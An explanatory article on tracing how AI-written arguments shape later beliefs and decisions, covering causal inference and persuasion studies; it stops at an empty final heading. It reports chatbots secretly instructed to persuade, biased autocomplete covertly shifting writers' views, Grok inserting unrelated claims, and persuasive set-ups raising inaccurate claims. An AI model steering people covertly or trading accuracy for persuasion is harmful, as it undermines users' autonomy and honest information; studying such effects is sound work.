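# Tracing How AI-Generated Arguments Shape Later Human Beliefs and Decisions

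## What does it mean to trace an AI's argument to a later belief?

Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes its answers by predicting a word or part of a word at a time. When someone who has used a chatbot later makes a case to a friend or a committee, some of the reasoning may be an AI-generated argument, meaning a reason or chain of reasons that a language model was the first to put into words. Tracing that argument involves two separate tasks, finding out where it came from and finding out what difference it made.

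### The chain from output to decision

In an invented example, Joan sits on a seven-member school board that has to cut its budget. The superintendent wants to close the smallest elementary school, which costs $900,000 a year to run, and Joan is inclined to agree. She asks a chatbot about the budget.

1. A model produces an argument. The chatbot's answer includes the point that most of the $900,000 is teachers' pay, and that the pupils will need teachers wherever they go, so the real saving is nearer $250,000.
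2. A person meets it. Joan reads that paragraph. This is exposure; merely having the chatbot on her phone would not count.
3. She adopts it. The point about teachers' pay becomes one of her own reasons, which is uptake.
4. The source drops away. A month later Joan remembers the point but not where she got it, since source memory can fail while memory for the content survives. Or she remembers perfectly well and leaves it out.
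5. She repeats it. At the board meeting she makes the case in her own words, and a colleague, Walt, passes it on to parents.
6. A belief or a decision changes. Joan now opposes the closure, Walt comes round to her side, and the board votes four to three to keep the school open.

An AI's argument can fail to influence a later belief at any step, and in practice it often fails at an early one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that people must both receive and accept a message to be persuaded by it. They gave some participants a chatbot instructed to argue about one economic policy whenever it was relevant, and 40% of those participants never saw the policy mentioned during the eight weeks.

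*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the closest published account of this chain. A person "offloads" a belief when an AI's output helps cause her to adopt it, she then reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide her later. One example is a philosophy student who repeats AI-structured arguments that her peers take to be her own. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but it points out that a person can feel she reached a belief independently even when it depends on an AI's output, which matters for any audit. It also distinguishes offloading from delegation, in which someone has the AI collect the arguments but makes the judgement herself. Joan probably thinks she was delegating, but whether she was depends on how she weighed the answer, which a transcript of the chat would not settle.

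Local officials already do much of what Joan does. *School board member uses AI to answer press questions* (Baldwin, 2026) reports that a trustee of the Charleston County School District used AI to answer a newspaper's campaign question. In Santa Clara, California, the mayor and a councilmember acknowledged using ChatGPT to research matters before the council, according to Local News Matters, so in that case AI's role was known.

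### Hidden steering and honest learning

Deliberate steering is the worry that draws most attention. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as a crude version of what a company could do more subtly by making its chatbot favour some sources or arguments over others. Joan could not notice that from a single answer.

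Errors can do damage without anyone intending it. Suppose the $250,000 figure is wrong, and four board members got it from the same chatbot. The board would then treat their agreement as four independent checks, when all four were relying on the same bad calculation. The risk is realistic, because in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

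But the figure may well be right, in which case Joan has learned something true and the board has avoided a mistake. *Just the Facts* (2026) covers 584 people whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell after a conversation with an AI. When asked what had persuaded them, they overwhelmingly named the AI's tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer named its expertise or trustworthiness. People don't reliably know why they changed their minds, so this is weak evidence of what persuaded them, but it does suggest that many of them felt they had been given reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the success of factual argument as good news, but also gives the pessimistic reply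 that each political side will hunt for, bend or invent the facts it needs.

An estimate of influence cannot distinguish a true argument from a false one, because both can shift a vote by the same amount. Someone still has to check separately whether the $250,000 figure is correct.

### Provenance and influence

Whether a text came from a model (provenance) is a separate question from whether a person would have believed or decided otherwise without it (influence). For Joan's speech to the board, the answers could be yes to both, no to both, or yes to only one.

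| | She would have opposed the closure anyway | Without the chatbot she would have backed the closure |
|---|---|---|
| **She reads out the chatbot's text** | Provenance yes, influence no: she had made up her mind and wanted a tidy speech | Both yes: the answer changed her mind and she copied it |
| **She writes every word herself** | Both no: she ignored the answer | Provenance no, influence yes: the answer changed her mind, and a month later she wrote her own speech |

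The bottom right cell is a problem for anyone trying to track influence by inspecting texts, because it is the case in which the chatbot changed a vote but a human wrote the speech. An AI-text detector, a program that judges from wording alone, would correctly classify the speech as human-written. The speech would also contain no watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices.

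With real records, we can usually trace a text to an AI but can't tell whether the AI changed the outcome. Through a public records request, Transformer obtained the ChatGPT logs of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. In Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh describes how Spell found another county's proposed rules for data centers and set about turning them into a Kingsland ordinance. The council later passed it unanimously, and one member praised the work while admitting to not knowing who had put it together, according to Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*. Evidence of provenance is rarely this good, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT changed what the council did. Spell wanted rules in place before he opened the chatbot, and he could have adapted the other county's text by hand. Much of the substance presumably came from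 that text.

Journalists in Washington State similarly found that about half the sentences in a letter from one mayor's office fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output (OPB, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, 2025). The letter was about a grant for the Lummi Nation, which did not get the money.

Influence, on this definition, is a comparison with an alternative that did not happen, so a claim of influence is incomplete unless it states the alternative. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call this alternative the "counterfactual foil". If Joan had not asked the chatbot, she might have relied on the superintendent's figure when she voted. Or she might have phoned the district's finance officer, who would have told her the same thing about teachers' pay as the chatbot did. The chatbot changed her vote compared with asking nobody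 but made no difference compared with the phone call, and both answers are right.

An investigator also cannot prove the whole chain by proving each link separately. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) notes that if A causes B and B causes C, A need not be a cause of C. Suppose the chatbot caused Joan to argue from teachers' pay, and her speech caused Walt to switch, because he would have voted for closure if she had kept quiet. Without the chatbot, however, Joan would have spoken about long bus rides for small children, and that would also have won Walt over. So the chatbot did not cause Walt's vote, even though each link holds.

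### Why one person's case stays open

Joan read the answer and opposed the closure, but it is uncertain whether the answer led her to oppose it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, treat this as a different kind of problem from predicting how such an answer will affect its readers. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and that it had caused the disease in particular women. The court was willing to consider the first claim for the highest dose, but it held that the plaintiffs could not establish the second for the two women whose cases it examined closely.

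Even an excellent experiment leaves this gap, and Dawid, Musio and Murtas show how wide it is with an example. Ann had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. In a large trial on people like her, 30 in every 100 recovered with aspirin and 12 in every 100 recovered without it. The trial cannot show how many people would recover either way. If all 12 who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it, then 18 of the 30 owe their recovery to the drug, which is 60%. If aspirin would somehow have kept those 12 from recovering, then all 30 owe their recovery to the drug. So the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

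In general, let RR be the outcome's rate among people who had the exposure divided by its rate among people who did not. The probability of causation (PC) for a person who had both the exposure and the outcome then satisfies

PC ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

The calculation for Ann can also be applied to Joan. In an invented example, 50% of board members who discuss a closure with a chatbot end up opposing it, compared with 40% of those who do not. RR is then 1.25, so the probability that the chatbot caused Joan's opposition is between 20% and 100%. That range is nearly useless for a claim about Joan, although a ten-point effect could decide many votes. The lower limit exceeds 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the rate of opposition.

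If we assume the argument never pushes anyone towards closure, the probability falls to exactly 20%, but nobody can check that assumption person by person. Data on what people do when left to choose for themselves can also narrow the limits, and in one of Dawid and colleagues' worked examples they narrow them to certainty. A note in Joan's diary from the day before she asked the chatbot would show that her view changed, but not that it would have stayed the same without the argument over the following month, with parents writing to her every week.

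### What random assignment can estimate

Random assignment lets researchers estimate an average effect across many people, though it doesn't supply the missing comparison for any one person. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives the example of an experimenter on a pavement in Madrid who flips a coin as each pedestrian approaches, looking up at the sky on heads and straight ahead on tails. If 55% of pedestrians look up after heads and 1% after tails, the experimenter's looking up caused the difference. The coin flip doesn't depend on who is approaching, so over thousands of flips the two groups of pedestrians are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

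The same design works for school boards. A researcher could recruit 2,000 members, have a random half discuss a school closure with a chatbot, and ask everyone's opinion of the closure a month later. Comparing members who use chatbots with members who don't would be much less convincing, since the users might have been more sceptical of closures to begin with.

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people to fill in a questionnaire and randomly vary what they read or whom they talk to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three, with 76,977 participants in all. People randomly assigned to the control group don't receive the treatment. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic, and untrained human persuaders moved their partners' agreement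 4.7 points further than that chat did.

Those are percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, or a 25% increase. In this literature, points sometimes refer to the share of people on one side. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 points towards the side the chatbot argued. Elsewhere, as in the 4.7 above, points are steps on an agreement scale from 0 to 100, where an average shift could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way.

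The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare results from studies with different scales. The basic-income conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, so one standard deviation was about 1.4 points.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the 21-point shift runs from 16.9 to 24.9. For eight weeks of unannounced persuasion, the corresponding estimate was 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That interval includes zero, so on this measure the data are compatible with no effect.

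An average effect can also hide effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins describe a hypothetical family of 20 in which a heart transplant kills six people who would have lived without it and saves six who would have died. The average effect is zero, even though the transplant determined whether 12 of them lived or died. Similarly, a chatbot that turned a hundred board members against a closure and another hundred in favour of it would look harmless if we measured only the average effect.

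Participants may also talk to each other, which causes a problem statisticians call interference. If Joan is in the chatbot group and Walt is in the control group, he hears the chatbot's argument from her when she speaks at the meeting. The two groups become more alike, and the comparison understates the effect. The researcher could assign whole boards instead of individual members, which would keep most of the talk inside each group and allow a comparison of actual votes. But 2,000 members of seven-person boards make fewer than 300 boards, so the estimate would be less precise.

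## How much do AI-written arguments change minds, and for how long?

A single conversation with an AI instructed to persuade typically moves people's agreement with a policy by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Roughly two fifths of that change remains after a month and a seventh after ten months. These are averages from experiments that paid people to take part, and they vary a good deal with the topic and what the researchers measured.

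### Right after the conversation

The three UK experiments with 76,977 participants are the broadest. Between December 2024 and May 2025, participants talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a political position drawn from a pool of 707. The average persuasive conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start.

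The researchers varied the models and their instructions, so they could also see what made a conversation more persuasive. Model size helped a little. They estimated that a model ten times larger than the largest of the time would be 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which the researchers attributed to new post-training. Of the eight strategies they instructed models to use, the most persuasive was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, had a smaller effect than any of these. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive option for each factor would move agreement by 15.9 points.

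Conversations were also more persuasive than a single AI-written message in these experiments. So the conversation figures probably overstate the effect of one paragraph on someone like Joan, who read a chatbot's answer and didn't argue with it.

Not everyone finds this advantage. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial American issues. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message, although a modest difference is still possible.

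Better evidence for the effect of conversation comes from Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited Americans in the days after two shootings, the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Of these, 472 people held conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 about the second. Participants randomly received a debunking conversation with Google's Gemini, a list of 15 sourced facts about the shooting, or a chat with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better pets. Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points in both experiments, while the list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point.

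Presidential candidates are a harder test than policies, since most people already have firm opinions of them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had an AI argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to referees in the paper's *Peer Review File*, the submitted version reported shifts of 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale among more than 2,000 participants. One referee asked how many people had changed sides, because someone whose support for a candidate falls from 100 to 98 will still vote for them. The final paper added elections in two other countries, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes its conclusion that the conversations "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would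 try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

An argument can also make people less sure of a view without persuading them of the opposite one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people that tested whether GPT-4 could strengthen or weaken their stated views. GPT-4 lowered their confidence, and the drop persisted for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could raise their confidence. If that holds more widely, an AI's argument would do more to weaken Joan's support for the closure than to strengthen it.

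### AI against human persuaders

Whether researchers found AI more persuasive than people depends heavily on when they asked. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared AI and human persuasion. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero.

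That average is weak evidence about current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons in the average, five used models from the GPT-3 family, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the results. Hölbling and colleagues could account for most of the differences by considering the model, format and topic together, but with only 12 comparisons, those factors could fit the results well by chance.

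Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The share of people in favor rose by 13.5 percentage points after a campaign-style video of a human advocate, and by an average of 20.3 after a conversation with an AI. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the AI typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. The comparison is useful for a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it doesn't show that an AI argues better than a person who has the same amount of time.

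From October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran much fairer contests between AI and human persuaders. Software randomly matched each participant on arrival with an AI or a live human, and did not reveal which. The text conversations covered ten UK policies and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Among the human persuaders, tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the policies.

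| Persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the policies a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
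| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could easily be due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

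In these contests, though, the human and AI persuaders were both strangers to the participant, and both typed their arguments. Walt heard the argument about teachers' pay from Joan, a colleague, so we can't tell from the contests whether an AI would have done better than she did.

### Speed, facts and accuracy

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and kept its replies to roughly the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

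The researchers think speed matters because it lets the AI fit in more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 went with about as large a gain in persuasiveness as an increase from 20 to 40.

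The fit is impressive, but I don't think it establishes causation, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed.

Slowing the AI simultaneously changed the length of its replies, the wait between them and the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive than they were.

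Other results also suggest that facts are only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to argue from information, it made no clear difference overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. In the days after the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, Gemini relied less on evidence than AIs do when they debunk older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. It reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about as much as it did after the Kirk assassination, when it had more facts to use.

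When the AIs made more claims, they also made more inaccurate ones. In the UK experiments with 76,977 participants, an automated fact-checker judged 81% of the AIs' claims accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

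The errors don't seem to make the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors didn't put people off either. In the contests with human persuaders, how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia.

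### What is left months later

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later survey. In the UK experiments with 76,977 participants, it was 36–42% after one month. For presidential candidates, the referees of Lin and colleagues' paper put it at about a third after more than a month.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from their contests. Of the 4,055 who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again five to ten months after the conversation (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval that includes zero (−1.1 to 1.9).

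These results don't show that AI's arguments last longer. If the human effect had shrunk in the same proportion as the AI's, about 1 point would have remained, which is well inside that interval. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, most likely because its initial effect was larger.

The one-month and ten-month figures fit together only if forgetting slows down. Suppose that the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every month. If *r* is the share that survives a month, the effect after *t* months is

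E(t) = E(0) × rᵗ.

If an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 40% of its size each month, it would be 12.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.001 points, after ten months. The observed effect, 1.9 points, is more than a thousand times larger. Even for people who returned after only five months, the formula gives 0.13 points. A curve that fits would drop to about 5 points in the first month and then lose around 11% of what remained in each of the next nine.

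But this curve joins two studies with different models, policies and participants. The conversations in the contests may have had more durable effects from the start. A steady loss of 17% a month, without slowing, would also take 12.9 points down to 1.9 in ten months. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people several times, for example after one, three and ten months.

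Hackenburg and colleagues did not register a plan for the follow-up in advance, and about three in ten people did not return for it. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead held up when the researchers adjusted for who came back. It also seems unlikely that participants were still trying to please the researchers ten months later.

The remaining 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their original shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it while the others went back to their old view. The difference matters for tracing influence, because in the second case an AI changed a few people's minds for good. The follow-up measured only people's opinions, so it can't show whether they still remembered the argument that persuaded them.

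### From one event to the next

An argument about one event could also affect what people believe about a later one. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged a second man with trying to kill him. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the conspiracy believers from their original study about the new incident. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. That conversation didn't cover the second incident, so it seems to have changed how they approached such events.

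The result was weaker after the Kirk assassination. About a month after the conversations, the researchers asked 872 returning participants about a more recent shooting at a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. Being in the debunking group made no detectable difference (an estimated drop of 0.5 points, with an interval from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.4-point rise). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but when the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

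They had also planned a second analysis, which follows individual changes in belief instead of comparing the groups. It fits the equation

later belief = a + b × belief before + c × belief after,

where "before" and "after" refer to the original conversation about Kirk. The number *c* is the persistence coefficient. Take two people who began with equally strong beliefs about Kirk's death, one of whom finished the conversation 10 points lower than the other. If *c* is 0.12, we would expect that person to be 1.2 points lower on the church shooting a month later. The estimates were 0.12 for the church shooting and 0.19 for other popular conspiracy theories, and both were statistically significant.

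That is consistent with finding no detectable difference between the groups. The conversation lowered belief about Kirk by around 7 points, and 12% of 7 is less than 1 point, which is far too small to detect in a comparison of 872 people.

The coefficient is weaker evidence than the group comparison would have been, because how much each person changed their mind was not randomly assigned. Some people may be readier to drop a suspicion when they hear a good objection. They would change more during the conversation and be less suspicious of the next shooting, even if the conversation had no lasting effect on them. Costello and colleagues argue that such confounding is unlikely, since only minutes separated the "before" and "after" ratings, but they still call the result merely suggestive. That seems right, because the short gap rules out most outside events but not differences in temperament.

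### Opinions and actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which an AI tried to get participants to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or to end the suffering of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, and they could stop at any point. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

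In the second experiment, how much a strategy raised support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with how much it raised signing. An AI that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the most effective at raising support, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. An AI that could mix all the strategies, including asking for small commitments and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

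Eight strategies are very few for measuring a correlation, and their effects on signing were so similar that random error could hide a real relationship. The first experiment also found no correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions, which somewhat strengthens the result. It is more informative that opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. The AI probably prompted many of the signers to act on a view they already held. An investigator who asked these signers only about their beliefs would find little change and could wrongly conclude that the AI had no influence.

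AI had a similar immediate effect on donations. In the last of the contests between AI and humans, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI increased them by 21.3%. When participants got another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

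Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are small commitments, and both experiments paid people for their attention. Attention is harder to get in ordinary life, where eight weeks of unannounced persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by only about a point. But it matters less if the effect fades for actions than for opinions, because a charity keeps the first donation whatever the donor does next time, and a vote to close a school likewise stands. If Joan's board votes the week after she talks to the chatbot, most of the effect may remain, but very little will remain if it votes the following year.

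## Does writing with an AI change the writer's own opinion?

In the experiments on conversation, the AI made a case and the person judged it, whereas a person using a writing assistant words the case with the AI. Suppose Joan is writing to parents about the closure in an email program with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as she types. When she pauses after "Closing the school would", the program suggests, in grey text, "save less than it seems, because the pupils will still need teachers." She presses tab to keep it, changes "seems" to "sounds", and adds a sentence about her daughter's teacher. It would be hard to separate the AI's argument from hers, and Joan may not feel that anything has tried to persuade her.

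### Essays about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that writing with an AI assistant can shift the writer's opinion on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or, for other participants, that it is bad.

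A separate panel of 500 people then judged the essays sentence by sentence. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of the effect came from people accepting suggestions for convenience, since it was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

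In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 in the opposite direction. The essays shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so an investigator who read only the essays would have overestimated how far the writers had changed their minds.

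Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before they started, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, but these answers also differed, by 0.14 standard deviations. The assistant had apparently changed people's accounts of their old opinions too. If so, asking Joan what she used to think would understate how much her opinion had changed.

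### Five more issues

Four of that study's five authors also worked on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances*. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in most detail. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group had no help, another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all leaning in favor of testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. The survey afterward mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

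People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The openly persuasive conversation about a basic income produced a shift of about the same size. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions differ, but the effect is large for a tool people use to save typing.

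The other experiment, with 1,097 people, fixed the main weakness of the 2023 design by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' opinions moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not move.

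Roughly three quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who probably disagreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, but only 10% of those who probably agreed with it did.

Telling participants that the assistant was biased did not detectably reduce the shift either, whether the researchers told them before they wrote or immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. That may be slightly too strong. If the 1,097 people were split evenly between no assistant, the assistant alone, a warning and a debriefing, each group had about 270 members, and the study could easily have missed a reduction of a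 quarter in the shift. But the warnings clearly didn't come close to eliminating it. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI.

### How writing could change the writer's mind

The simplest explanation is that the suggestion gave Joan new information. It brought up teachers' pay, which she hadn't thought about, and she found the point convincing. On this account, writing made no difference, and she would have changed her mind just as much if she had read the point in a leaflet.

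Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, gives the writing a much bigger role. It holds that people without a firm view work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. When a neighbor asks Joan about the closure, she remembers writing a letter against it. Nobody made her write it, so she concludes that she must be against it.

In self-persuasion, Joan is persuaded by the reasons she finds for herself. The suggestion points her toward opposing the closure, and to finish the paragraph she searches her memory for things that fit, such as her daughter's teacher or the long bus ride, but not for reasons to close the school. When the neighbor asks, the reasons against closure come to mind first, and she trusts them because they are hers. Williams-Ceci also mentions cognitive dissonance, in which Joan would notice that her letter went further than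 her beliefs and adjust her beliefs to match.

The most direct test of the information account is the group that read a fixed list of the AI's arguments. They shifted less than people who had the suggestions while writing, so information alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that the influence came partly from people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but people may simply have read the suggestions with more attention than the list. The list came all at once before the essay, while the suggestions appeared one at a time at the cursor, fitted to a half-finished sentence, just when the writer was looking for something to say.

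About 30% of participants with the assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing this group with the control group is not a randomized comparison. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Those who rejected everything therefore probably started further from the AI's position than average, which would make a shift towards it harder to find. This makes the result look credible, and it counts against the idea that people have to accept the AI's sentences before they can infer an opinion from them.

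They may still have used the assistant's ideas. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They found that writers stopped asking themselves what they thought and began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another found the assistant too positive and argued against it, so its suggestions still determined the subject.

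The logs show the same pattern. The odds that a topic, such as addiction or bullying, appeared in an essay were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. When only the words people typed themselves were counted, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already written. Someone whose essay was already moving towards the topic of bullying would get more suggestions about it.

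The debriefing may help distinguish self-perception from self-persuasion. If Joan inferred her opinion from her letter, learning that the assistant was biased should weaken that inference by giving her another explanation for what she wrote. If she now has three good reasons for her opinion, the news should make little difference. Telling people about the bias afterwards made no detectable difference, which slightly favors self-persuasion. But the result fits the information account equally well, because a good point about teachers' pay is still good if it came from a biased assistant.

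Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the information account. The assistant affected people's first sentences as much as their later ones, and they reason that convincing arguments should have worked gradually. This seems weak because it relies on what people wrote, and a suggestion can change a sentence immediately without changing the writer's mind.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. An experiment designed to do so could show some people the suggestions while they wrote about something else, have others copy out the same text, and ask a third group to argue the AI's side unaided. If the third group shifted as much as people with the assistant, the AI's main contribution would be choosing the side, and the writers would be persuading themselves.

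### Whose text and whose opinion

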